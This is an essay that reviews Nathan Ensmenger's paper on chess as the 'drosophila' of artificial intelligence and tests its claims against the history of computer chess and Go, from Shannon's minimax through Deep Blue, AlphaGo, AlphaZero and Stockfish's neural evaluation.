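# Nathan Ensmenger's paper on chess and AI, tested against later game-playing systems and benchmarks

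## What Ensmenger argued about chess and AI

Mathematicians proposed chess-playing programs in the 1940s, working ones appeared in the late 1950s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. For much of that time, researchers in artificial intelligence treated chess as their model problem, a simple, standard task studied in the hope of learning about harder ones. They often compared it with drosophila, the fruit fly on which geneticists worked out much of what they know about heredity. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argued that the choice of chess unintentionally steered researchers towards a method that won tournaments but taught them little about intelligence.

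Ensmenger is a historian of computing who trained first as an engineer and then in the history and sociology of science, according to his Indiana University staff page, *Nathan Ensmenger*. He studies software and the people who write it, and his book *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010) is about the rise of the computer expert in American business and politics. His chess paper appeared in *Social Studies of Science*, online in 2011 and in print in February 2012. It won the 2013 Maurice Daumas Prize, according to his website's page *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (2011).

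### The fruit fly comparison

According to Ensmenger, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to explain in 1965 why he was using expensive computer time for correspondence chess at a physics institute in Moscow. He answered that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence. The evidence for the remark is thin. John McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of AI, credited it to Kronrod from memory in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*. He placed it "probably in 1966", during a telegraph match between the Moscow institute and Stanford, where McCarthy worked. He thought Kronrod "may have used it" to fend off physicists who wanted the machine back. Ensmenger concedes that nobody quite knows what Kronrod meant, and he is more interested in how later researchers used the phrase.

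Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, compared chess to the fruit fly in print in 1973, though he was referring to psychology, where he saw chess as a standard test-bed for hypotheses. He had also made a much larger claim, that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger's paper dates that line to 1973, but his lecture slides, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (2011), give the correct year, 1958, so Simon was making the case for chess well before he compared it to the fruit fly.

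Ensmenger takes the comparison between chess and the fruit fly more seriously than the people who coined it. He draws on *Lords of the Fly*, in which the historian of science Robert Kohler describes the fly laboratory as an ecological niche where a wild insect became an artificial animal. Between 1910 and 1940, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students inbred "standard" flies and organised a network for exchanging stocks, and their working habits spread along with the flies. Morgan took up the fly partly because, according to the history *Drosophila melanogaster*, he wanted something cheaper than mice that he could breed in a cramped laboratory.

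The fruit fly breeds fast and has visible mutations, which suits it to transmission genetics, the study of how traits pass from parents to offspring. As geneticists adopted the fly, that work came to dominate, and they neglected embryology, the study of how an organism develops. Ensmenger draws the premise of his paper from this history, that choosing an experimental organism is "never an epistemologically neutral decision". Scientists pick a tool partly because it is handy, then drift towards the questions it helps them answer. If chess was AI's fruit fly, one should ask which questions it led researchers to study and which it led them to neglect.

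### How a chess program chooses a move

Ensmenger's answer depends on one algorithm, which the mathematician Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon thought chess had no practical importance in itself, but he wanted to use it as a "wedge" for attacking other problems, such as translation, telephone call routing and logical deduction. Chess suited him because it has exact rules and a definite goal, is difficult but not impossibly so, and fits the digital computer. People also generally believed that chess required thinking, so a machine that played it well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

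In principle a computer could play perfectly by tracing every line to the end of the game and working backwards. In practice there are about 30 legal moves in a typical position, and Shannon put the number of possible games of 40 moves a side at around 10^120. A program therefore has to stop somewhere and estimate. The part that does this is the evaluation function, which gives a position a score. Shannon offered a crude one, in which the score $f$ is White's total $V$ minus Black's. He worked out each side's total in the same way:

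$$V = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B+N) + P - 0.5(D+S+I) + 0.1M$$

The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P count a side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are structural weaknesses, and M counts its legal moves. A positive $f$ favours White. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else.

Minimax is the rule for turning such scores into a move, on the assumption that each side always picks the continuation best for itself. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so with one move for each side White chooses the move $i$ that achieves

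$$\max_i \; \min_j \; f(i,j)$$

where $j$ runs over Black's replies. A deeper search adds further layers, alternating between the two sides, and carries the scores back to the present position.

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The program examines B first and finds that the replies score +1 and 0. Black would choose the 0, so B is worth 0 to White. The program then turns to A, where Black's first reply scores −2. Black can always pick that reply, so A is worth at most −2, which is worse than B whatever the other reply scores. The program skips the other reply, which would have scored +3, and White plays B.

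Programmers call this shortcut alpha–beta pruning. It always reaches the minimax answer and saves work by ignoring lines that cannot change it. The amount saved depends on the order in which the program examines the moves, so a program that started with A would have needed all four scores. In a real search, a whole tree of continuations would follow the skipped reply, so skipping it at the right time saves a lot of work. Ensmenger credits the technique to Simon, Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw in 1958, with several others, including McCarthy, arriving at it at about the same time.

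None of this fixes the weakness of the scores, which are estimates made wherever the search stops. Shannon gave the example of an exchange of queens. If the search ends just after White takes the black queen, the count puts White nine points ahead, although Black will take White's queen on the next move. This is an example of the horizon effect, in which a search misses a disaster or a win just past the last position it examines. Ensmenger illustrates the effect with a position in which White wins in ten moves, but a search of fewer than 20 plies (a ply is one move by one side) fails to find the win. The usual remedy, quiescence search, continues past the limit until the position settles.

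Shannon used the name Type A for a search that examines all moves to a fixed depth, now known as brute force. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes a move even at a million positions a second. He expected such a program to be "both slow and a weak player". He preferred a Type B, or selective, search, which follows forcing sequences until the position settles and drops moves that look pointless. Good players seemed to work that way. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master thinking aloud about one position considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all.

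Alpha–beta pruning and selective search both leave out moves, but alpha–beta leaves out only those that provably cannot affect the result. A Type A program therefore gets the same answer with alpha–beta as without it. A Type B program uses selective search, which estimates which moves deserve attention and can discard the best one.

Ensmenger reads Shannon's preference for Type B as a preference for machines that reason as people do. Shannon's text supports this only in part. Shannon held up the chess master as the example of efficient search, but he also said he was not proposing to design the machine's strategy "in our own image". He wanted a strategy matched to the computer's strengths, combining some selection with more "brutal calculation" than a human would use.

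### Why programmers settled on minimax

Shannon described only the Type A program in detail, and that is the one people built on. Ensmenger gives mostly practical reasons for this. Minimax was easy to understand and to program, even on weak machines. Peter Jennings's *Microchess* of 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Minimax also tolerated errors. The evaluation function, move generator and quiescence search were largely independent, so a programmer could change one without breaking the others, and only the evaluation function required real knowledge of chess. An amateur could tinker with such a program for years and see some improvement each time.

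Above all, the programs got better whenever the hardware did. Ensmenger says that performance scaled linearly with processing power, which is a little too strong. The number of positions a program can examine grows in proportion to processing speed, but search depth grows far more slowly because each additional ply multiplies the positions to examine. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that faster computers made programs play better without new ideas, which is correct. Few other approaches to AI offered a similar advantage. Ensmenger writes that researchers almost completely abandoned the Type B alternatives after the minimax program Chess 4.0 won the Association for Computing Machinery's computer championship in the early 1970s.

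### Why they were playing chess at all

The merits of minimax don't explain why AI researchers chose chess over checkers, Nim or Go, which also have exact rules and clear winners. On this question Ensmenger follows Kohler most closely, looking at the culture around chess as well as the game itself.

Chess had prestige in Europe and America, where educated people took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. No one there would have said the same of Nim, and few people outside Asia played Go. Turing and Shannon both played chess. Employers in the early computer industry recruited chess players as programmers, so many programmers already found the game interesting. Chess also had a written notation, and with it a huge stock of recorded games, standard openings and endgame puzzles that programmers could feed into a machine or use to check its play.

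Chess also had the Elo rating system, which the US Chess Federation had adopted by the 1960s. It gives each player a number that rises or falls with results against opponents of known strength, so chess programmers could report progress in a form anyone could follow. People working on natural language had no such number, which was a serious disadvantage in the late 1960s and 1970s, when the field was under attack for failing to deliver what it had promised.

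Tournaments made the progress visible. In 1967 MacHack Six, a program from MIT, became the first to beat a human in official tournament play. AI researchers also set it against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had mocked the chess programs of the day in a broad critique of AI, and it won. As Ensmenger points out, the result had no bearing on the critique, but it was a great spectacle. The Cold War drew more attention to computer chess, and in the first match between two programs, McCarthy's American program lost to one from Kronrod's Soviet institute. Ivars Peterson (1997) reported in *Science News* that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had set up a $100,000 award for computer chess in 1980, and that it went to the Deep Blue team in 1997.

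Researchers whose work would be judged at the next tournament had good reason to choose the small, dependable gains of minimax over a risky attempt to model human thought. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had insisted that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons. Ensmenger argues that researchers gave up that aim because tournaments did not reward it.

### Deep Blue and the racing flies

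Deep Blue took the method about as far as funding then allowed. Its 480 custom chips examined 200 million positions a second, enough to look six to eight moves ahead on average. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov in a six-game match. The win surprised specialists too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) recalled telling his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

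For Ensmenger, the victory fulfilled the chess programme but showed how little substance it had. IBM had spent millions of dollars on a machine that played six games against one opponent, and then took it apart. He quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter: "My God, I used to think chess required thought". Psychologists had found that human players seldom look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. People and computers were in effect playing different games, and Ensmenger concludes that few people had much interest in the computers' version.

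Ensmenger's strongest support comes from McCarthy, who was not hostile to computer chess. McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), a review written for *Science* just after the match, compared the field to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding "racing Drosophila". There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

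In the review, McCarthy named three habits of human players that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess. People consider only the promising moves, as early programs did until programmers dropped the practice in about 1969. People also reject a move because it resembles one that has already failed, which an early Soviet program could do too. Finally, they divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then think about how the regions interact. Chess programmers could do without all three habits because a position has only about 40 moves and computers were fast. McCarthy expected that Go programs would need them because a position can have up to 361 moves.

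McCarthy blamed the emphasis on tournaments but still thought well of chess. He proposed contests with severe limits on computing power, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that a programmer could win only by having better ideas. In 1989 he had already complained that computer chess belonged to "sportsmen and businessmen", who had little reason to publish how their programs worked. Ensmenger largely agrees that the problem was less the game itself than how minimax had shaped computer chess. This fits a little awkwardly with his suggestion that another game might have served AI better, because switching games would have helped only if minimax failed at the new one.

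### Five claims to test

Ensmenger says early on that he does not mean to give "a definitive answer" to the question in his title, whether chess was AI's drosophila. He concludes that it probably was not, if an experimental organism is measured by the fundamental theory it produces. But he finds the parallel impossible to ignore if the measure is how far a field and its favourite object reshaped each other. He is less careful about dates. His abstract is about how chess shaped AI research in the 1970s, while the text refers to the previous half-century. His argument could be right about the 1970s without holding for the whole fifty years.

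With that in mind, the paper contains five claims that one can check separately.

1. Work on chess drew AI researchers away from other problems. If so, people, money or attention should have moved to chess at the expense of other work. Ensmenger mentions hundreds of papers on computer chess but does not compare them with the output of the rest of the field. One anecdote in *AI as Sport* points the other way: in the 1970s a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, asked that a student's dissertation on chess not acknowledge the agency's support.

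2. The success of minimax shut out selective search. This fails if strong programs kept some selection or later recovered it. There is reason for doubt already, since McCarthy added a footnote to his review saying that Deep Blue itself did some selective pruning deep in the tree. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* entry, most programs today are closer to Type A but have some of the character of Type B.

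3. Computer chess yielded little theory. The test is whether researchers took ideas from it that proved useful elsewhere. Much depends on what one counts. McCarthy listed several people who had used chess to study intelligence outside the tournaments, including Barbara Liskov, who showed that what chess books teach about certain endgames is a way of judging whether one position improves on another, and not a procedure for winning.

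4. Computer chess had "no such second act" as the fruit fly had. When chromosome mapping became routine, geneticists brought wild flies into the laboratory and used them to study whole populations. Later the fly even returned to the neglected subject: the 1995 Nobel Prize went to three drosophila researchers for work on early embryonic development, as *The secret lives of Drosophila flies* recounts. The claim fails if AI researchers likewise went back to chess and learned something new from it, and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, is the obvious candidate.

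5. Go might have led the field elsewhere. Nobody can rerun the 1950s with a different board, so later events can test only a weaker version of this: whether Go, once researchers put serious effort into it, demanded methods that chess had not, and whether those methods proved useful outside games. When Ensmenger wrote, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs. AlphaGo was less than five years away.

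## What historians have made of the argument

Later writers on chess and AI have mostly used Ensmenger's paper for background, without testing whether chess steered AI research. Better evidence on that comes from computer chess researchers, who spent much of the 1990s arguing about the state of their own field. This evidence supports Ensmenger's account of how tournaments shaped computer chess, but gives less support to the idea that computer chess shaped the rest of AI.

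### Who cites the paper, and for what

Hansen Hsu, a historian and curator, wrote a two-part essay on AI and games for the Computer History Museum. In the first part, Hsu cites Ensmenger only once, on the acclaim for Deep Blue's victory, which admirers compared to the moon landing. But Hsu gives much the same account of chess programs as Ensmenger does, and writes that by the 1980s chess had become "a computer design problem, not an AI problem". The two historians differ on how much this mattered outside computer chess. Hsu thinks chess programs were largely irrelevant to AI by 1997.

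*AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu 2020) moves on to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hsu treats the match as a victory for programs that learn from data over programs with hand-written rules, and leaves open whether skill at games carries over to anything else. AlphaGo is an obvious test of Ensmenger's suggestion that Go might have taken AI in a different direction, but Hsu does not discuss Ensmenger.

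The sociologist Fabian Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, relies on Ensmenger more heavily. He cites Ensmenger on the prestige of chess and its place in early AI, and for the judgement that Deep Blue's methods were no basis for intelligent behaviour in general. Anicker himself studies how superhuman engines have affected professional chess. He collected 271 hours of transcribed commentary, about 2.2 million words, from five world championships and six Candidates tournaments (which select the challenger) held between 2013 and 2024. The sample includes 14 hours from 2013 and four or five randomly chosen videos from each later event. He examined how commentators used words such as "engine", "computer" and "human", and read the key passages closely.

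The commentators said "the engine says" or "the computer says" 158 times, as if engines had opinions. When they praised a move the engine rated poorly, they tended to call it good "practically speaking". Anicker concludes that engines have become the only recognised authority on what counts as a good move. This is evidence about chess players, so it can't confirm a judgement about AI research.

Anicker's explanation of why Deep Blue's methods did not generalise is more useful, because it differs from Ensmenger's. Deep Blue's programmers worked with strong players to write the evaluation function by hand, and could include only what those players could put into words. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on AlphaZero, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In 2019 it outperformed the best hand-coded engine while examining about a thousandth as many moves a minute. Anicker therefore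 sees hand-coded knowledge as the main obstacle. Ensmenger blames deep search, a different part of the program, and fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

Stephanie Dick's short history of the field, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), cites Ensmenger's book on programmers but not his chess paper, and uses McCarthy's review when discussing Deep Blue. Her argument still bears on his, because she describes AI researchers in general giving up trying to reproduce human thought and accepting whatever performed well. If that happened across the field, including in areas without chess tournaments, tournaments are unlikely to be the whole reason it happened in chess.

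Paolo Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared press coverage, broadcasts and documentaries about the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches. IBM and the broadcasters presented the Deep Blue match as a struggle between humanity and an obscure machine, while DeepMind and the media presented the AlphaGo match as a fruitful collaboration. His comparison fits Ensmenger's view of the matches as spectacle and extends it to corporate marketing. But a company can get publicity from a match without changing what researchers elsewhere work on.

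The fruit fly comparison is still used despite Ensmenger's criticism. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, quotes Kronrod's remark as a point in favour of chess.

### Was chess central to AI?

Ensmenger writes that computer chess "came to dominate mid 20th century approaches to AI research". His only citation count, given in a note, is more than 981 for a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase. That paper is about human skill at chess, so its citations are poor evidence of what AI researchers were doing.

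According to Hsu, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told a 2020 conference panel that research on games had held steady as a share of all AI research while the number of papers had risen. A steady share would mean that games had not been crowding out other work. But Hsu gives no figures or starting date, and the remark covers all games, so it can't settle what happened with chess in the 1970s.

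There is testimony about funding for chess research, but there are no figures. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, by Levinson, Feng-hsiung Hsu (who designed Deep Blue's chips) and colleagues (1991), sets out the positions of a panel at a major AI conference. Ensmenger cites the panel as evidence that researchers increasingly saw chess as a dead end. Some of the panellists did, but the session was meant to promote chess, and its organisers complained of "a lack of appreciation for the field in the AI community". One panellist, David Wilkins, thought it significant that chess had produced so many results with so little funding. These people had an interest in asking for more support, but they would probably not have needed to ask if chess had dominated AI.

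The timing is also awkward for Ensmenger's argument. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* entry, AI researchers lost interest in chess from the 1970s, as brute-force programs took over. If so, brute force came to dominate computer chess while the rest of the field was leaving. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the checkers program Chinook, said in 1991 that research using chess as a test-bed had turned into research on chess, which was of little interest to anyone else in AI. By 1997 even the link between computer chess and AI was in doubt. The first paper listed in AAAI's workshop collection *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) is called "Does Deep Blue use AI?"

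Other approaches to AI also did well without chess. Hansen Hsu's Computer History Museum essay describes the rise of expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum and others developed them from the 1960s, on the principle that a program with more knowledge needs less search. By the 1980s expert systems supported many commercial companies, while chess programmers were moving toward more search and less knowledge. Neural networks lost the most ground, but Hsu attributes this to a critical book that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969, not to chess.

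Hsu also suggests that some researchers may have chosen chess partly because they were already committed to search, whereas Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess led researchers to search. Newell and Simon believed that intelligence in general was search guided by rules of thumb. They used the same idea in the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and in their General Problem Solver. Chess appealed to them because it suited a method they already favoured.

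A narrower version of Ensmenger's claim still holds. The researchers who stayed with chess cared so much about winning that AI lost a good test-bed. The 1991 panellists thought so, and several wanted AI to use chess as a test-bed again.

### What other researchers took from computer chess

Ensmenger's claim that computer chess yielded little theory has to contend with iterative deepening, a technique that chess programmers adopted in the 1970s. The program searches one ply ahead, then starts again and searches two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. This sounds wasteful, but the last pass is far larger than all the earlier ones together. If the program examines $b$ moves in each position, a search to depth $d$ ends in about $b^d$ positions. The earlier passes end in

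$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^{d-1} = \frac{b^d - b}{b-1} < \frac{b^d}{b-1}$$

positions between them. Hansen Hsu's Computer History Museum essay puts $b$ for chess at about 6 once alpha–beta pruning has done its work, in which case the earlier passes add less than a fifth. In return the program always has a move ready. It also learns from each pass which moves to examine first in the next, so alpha–beta can skip more of them.

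Hsu traces the technique to Chess 4.5, which in 1976 became the first program to win a human tournament. The technique doesn't depend on chess, and Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that it applied to other kinds of search. In Levinson and colleagues, Wilkins lists other ideas that spread from chess to the rest of AI, including methods for enumerating databases and for grouping information into chunks. But Schaeffer doubted that the results justified thirty years of effort, and called most current work on chess programs "engineering, not science". He also expected conventional methods to fall short of the world champion "for a long time to come". Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. In *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Schaeffer credited the strength of game programs partly to "major algorithmic insights".

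Another panel took up the question directly in 1998. Nau (1999), in *AI Game-Playing Techniques*, reports that most of the panellists thought research on games had produced ideas useful elsewhere. Their examples came mainly from other games, however:

- Schaeffer had developed parallel algorithms for Chinook that were finding use in DNA sequencing.
- Gerald Tesauro's learning algorithms for backgammon had inspired work on lift control and on scheduling for the space shuttle.
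- Planning methods for bridge were proving useful in manufacturing.

The panel did credit early research on alpha–beta with laying a foundation for theories of heuristic search, which researchers had used in many areas of AI. But Nau concluded that several of the more useful ideas had little to do with minimax. Schaeffer, who built game-playing programs, came very close to Ensmenger's argument. He regretted that deeper search improved play so reliably, because it had led researchers to spend too much effort on tiny gains in the efficiency of alpha–beta.

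Ideas from games were also slow to reach other researchers, as Aske Plaat noted in *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game-tree search that he wrote before Deep Blue's victory. Some later uses of search did not come from chess. The A* algorithm, which many navigation apps use to find routes, came from work on a robot called Shakey. Chess programmers did pass on some general techniques and part of a theory of search, but they did not produce the theory of intelligence that Simon had hoped for.

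### Deep Blue, minimax and brute force

Ensmenger says that Deep Blue's workings were never revealed "to the satisfaction of the research community", and suggests that prizes and competition encouraged the secrecy. But its builders had published a good deal about it. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) described the custom hardware in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) gave a 27-page account of the whole system, with reasons for some of their design decisions. Ensmenger cites neither paper, though he does cite an article on solved games from the same journal volume as the second (dblp, *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 134*). He doesn't say who was dissatisfied or why. Perhaps some researchers wanted more than these papers offered, such as a working machine to test.

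The 2002 paper also complicates his description of Deep Blue as pure brute force. Campbell and colleagues list "a strong emphasis on search extensions" among the reasons for its success. Extensions make a search selective by following certain lines of play further than others. Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu had helped to develop one such method by 1988, in a paper subtitled "Adding selectivity to brute force searching".

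Ensmenger's wider argument confuses minimax with brute force. Brute force is a way of deciding which moves to search, and a program that searches selectively needs minimax just as much. Suppose one program examines all 30 moves in each position and another keeps only the 7 most promising. After four plies the first has 810,000 positions to score and the second has 2,401, but both can then use minimax to choose a move. Ensmenger partly recognises this, since he counts the "plausible move generator", which selects moves, as a component of minimax. Elsewhere he treats selective search as an alternative to minimax. Tournaments rewarded wide, deep search, so his argument would be clearer if he blamed brute force instead of minimax.

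Brute force also took longer to displace the alternatives than Ensmenger suggests. He dates their end to the early 1970s in one passage and to the end of the 1960s in another. Selective programs were rare by 1980, but one of them, Chaos, tied for first place at that year's world championship with Belle, a brute-force machine with special hardware. Belle won the play-off convincingly, as Tony Marsland recounts in *Computer Chess and Search*.

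### Evidence about a road not taken

Ensmenger's boldest suggestion is that brute force drew researchers away from more productive work. *The Play's the Thing*, a paper for a history of science meeting in July 2026, offers archival evidence on part of this claim. It draws on personal papers to reconstruct what British computer scientists thought about games between 1945 and 1956. Turing thought it "quite easy" to write a program that could win at chess, and he thought intelligence lay in departures from that kind of disciplined computation. He and Christopher Strachey wanted machines that could surprise people and make mistakes. They therefore had an alternative idea of what games were for before the first working chess programs existed.

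A count of papers by topic could show whether work on selective search, or on language, shrank as brute-force chess grew. Ensmenger doesn't attempt one. Even a clear decline wouldn't show that brute-force chess caused it, because researchers also abandon methods that don't work. Grant files and letters might show why people dropped this work.

Historians cannot learn from archives what the abandoned work would have achieved with more support. Robert Levinson's chess program Morph, which Levinson and colleagues describe, illustrates the difficulty. It started without piece values, learned patterns from its own games and looked only one ply ahead. It borrowed from neural networks and from temporal-difference learning, in which a program adjusts its estimates by comparing successive predictions. Few people in computer chess were taking this approach in 1991, and in hindsight it looks promising.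 But Hsu attributes the later success of neural networks to huge datasets and powerful graphics processors. Researchers in the 1970s had neither, and would not have had them if they had chosen a different game.

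## What later game-playing systems show

When Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, they had only recently become that good. Minimax with alpha–beta pruning had never worked well in Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so searching four plies ahead without pruning covers about 3.9 billion positions in Go and about 1.5 million in chess. Nobody had found a good evaluation function for Go either.

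Risi and Preuss (2020) recount in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* that Rémi Coulom got around both problems in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. The program spends most of its search on moves that have done well so far. It judges a position by playing random games to the end and counting the wins, so it needs no hand-written scoring function. Coulom's program Crazy Stone held its own against a 65-year-old professional who gave it a four-stone head start, according to ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol*. Aske Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* that the method shocked researchers brought up on minimax because it deliberately overlooked some moves. Go had therefore already led programmers away from computer chess methods by the time Ensmenger suggested that it might.

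### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, which Silver, Huang and colleagues trained in three stages (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016).

1. They trained a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from games that people had played online. It learned to predict the human expert's move 57% of the time, when the best earlier result was 44%.

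2. They had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. With no search at all, it then won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

3. They trained a value network to predict the winner from a position, which made it a learned evaluation function. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, since successive positions differ by one stone and share an outcome. They fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

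During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. At each position $s$ on the way down the tree, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1, move A has $Q = 0.52$, $P = 0.5$ and $N = 9$, and move B has $Q = 0.48$, $P = 0.2$ and $N = 1$. A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.58, so the program searches B next. If B's average stays the same, its score drops to about 0.55 and the search returns to A.

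When a simulation reaches the edge of the search tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of one quick playout and uses that average to update every move along the path. When the search ends, it plays the move it visited most.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. McCarthy had predicted in 1997 that Go programs would need to concentrate on promising moves, reject moves by analogy and analyse the board region by region, as human players do. AlphaGo did concentrate on promising moves, as he predicted, but nobody programmed it to do the other two, so he was probably wrong that Go programs would need them.

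### What AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo had learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no human games, opening book or hand-written evaluation function. They also stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board. They trained a separate copy for each game, with the same network design and almost the same settings.

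A single network now does both jobs, producing move probabilities $p$ and an expected result $v$. It starts with random weights and plays itself, using tree search to choose each move. The search yields its own move probabilities $\pi$, based on how often it visited each move, and the game yields a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

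The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third discourages large weights. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, which in turn improves the search.

The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) was the first report of AlphaZero's chess. It described a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading alpha–beta program, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. According to the blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move, too little memory for its hardware, and no opening book.

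The 2018 paper addressed most of this. Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its championship matches, with three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. In the main match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57% of the points, a clear but not overwhelming lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero also won by large margins against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

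AlphaZero did this while searching about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggested that it compensated by concentrating on the best lines, which Shannon had originally proposed and which they called "arguably a more humanlike approach".

That is about half right. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy* quotes Shannon on two improvements to brute force: selecting which variations to explore, and following forcing lines until the position settles. AlphaZero does the first but has no rule for the second, and relies on its network to judge whatever position it reaches. It also never permanently discards a move, whereas a Type B program may. AlphaZero can always return to a move it has neglected. "Humanlike" also overstates the resemblance, since AlphaZero examines 3.6 million positions in a minute, while de Groot's master considered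 44 in all.

### Did brute force lose?

Measured by positions searched per second, AlphaZero used far less brute force than the program it beat. But that measure leaves out most of AlphaZero's computing. Evaluating a position takes far more computation with a large neural network than with a conventional formula, and the network has to be trained before the match.

For AlphaZero's chess training, DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips (TPUs) for about nine hours to generate games of self-play, and 16 newer chips to train the network. The machine that played the matches had four of the older chips and would have needed about 15 months to generate the same games. AlphaZero searched selectively during a game because it had done so much computing beforehand.

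In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), draws on the history of game programs to argue that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He says search and learning scale best. He thinks Deep Blue won by "massive, deep search", while researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess complained that people didn't play that way. He sees the same pattern in Go twenty years later, with self-play added.

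Ensmenger and Sutton agree that brute-force chess programs improved with the hardware and that more human-like methods couldn't keep up. Ensmenger takes this as a sign that the field had moved away from studying intelligence, while Sutton thinks the mistake was trying to copy human thinking. They disagree mainly about what AI is for. AlphaZero's victories do little to support Sutton's view if the aim is to understand how people think, but Ensmenger's complaint that chess programs used the wrong methods matters much less if the aim is to build capable machines.

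Parts of Sutton's history are questionable. He writes that most computer-chess researchers in 1997 had pursued methods based on human understanding, yet selective programs were already rare by 1980. Deep Blue also relied less purely on search than he implies. In a reply to Sutton, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature, which concerned rooks placed behind pawns that could capture other pawns, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost heavily to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

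Later developments in computer chess fit neither moral neatly. Leela Chess Zero, modelled on AlphaZero, beat Stockfish 106–94 in a Chess.com championship that began in March 2020. In August, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, which they described in *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020). Users could choose between the network and the hand-written evaluation function, and both options kept the alpha–beta search. The next release, Stockfish 12, used the network by default. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

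The developers tested the change over 100,000 games and measured a gain of about 90 Elo points. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version searched more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as before. It still played better because it evaluated positions more accurately. For a later release, Stockfish 14, the developers trained the alpha–beta program's network partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela, a descendant of AlphaZero.

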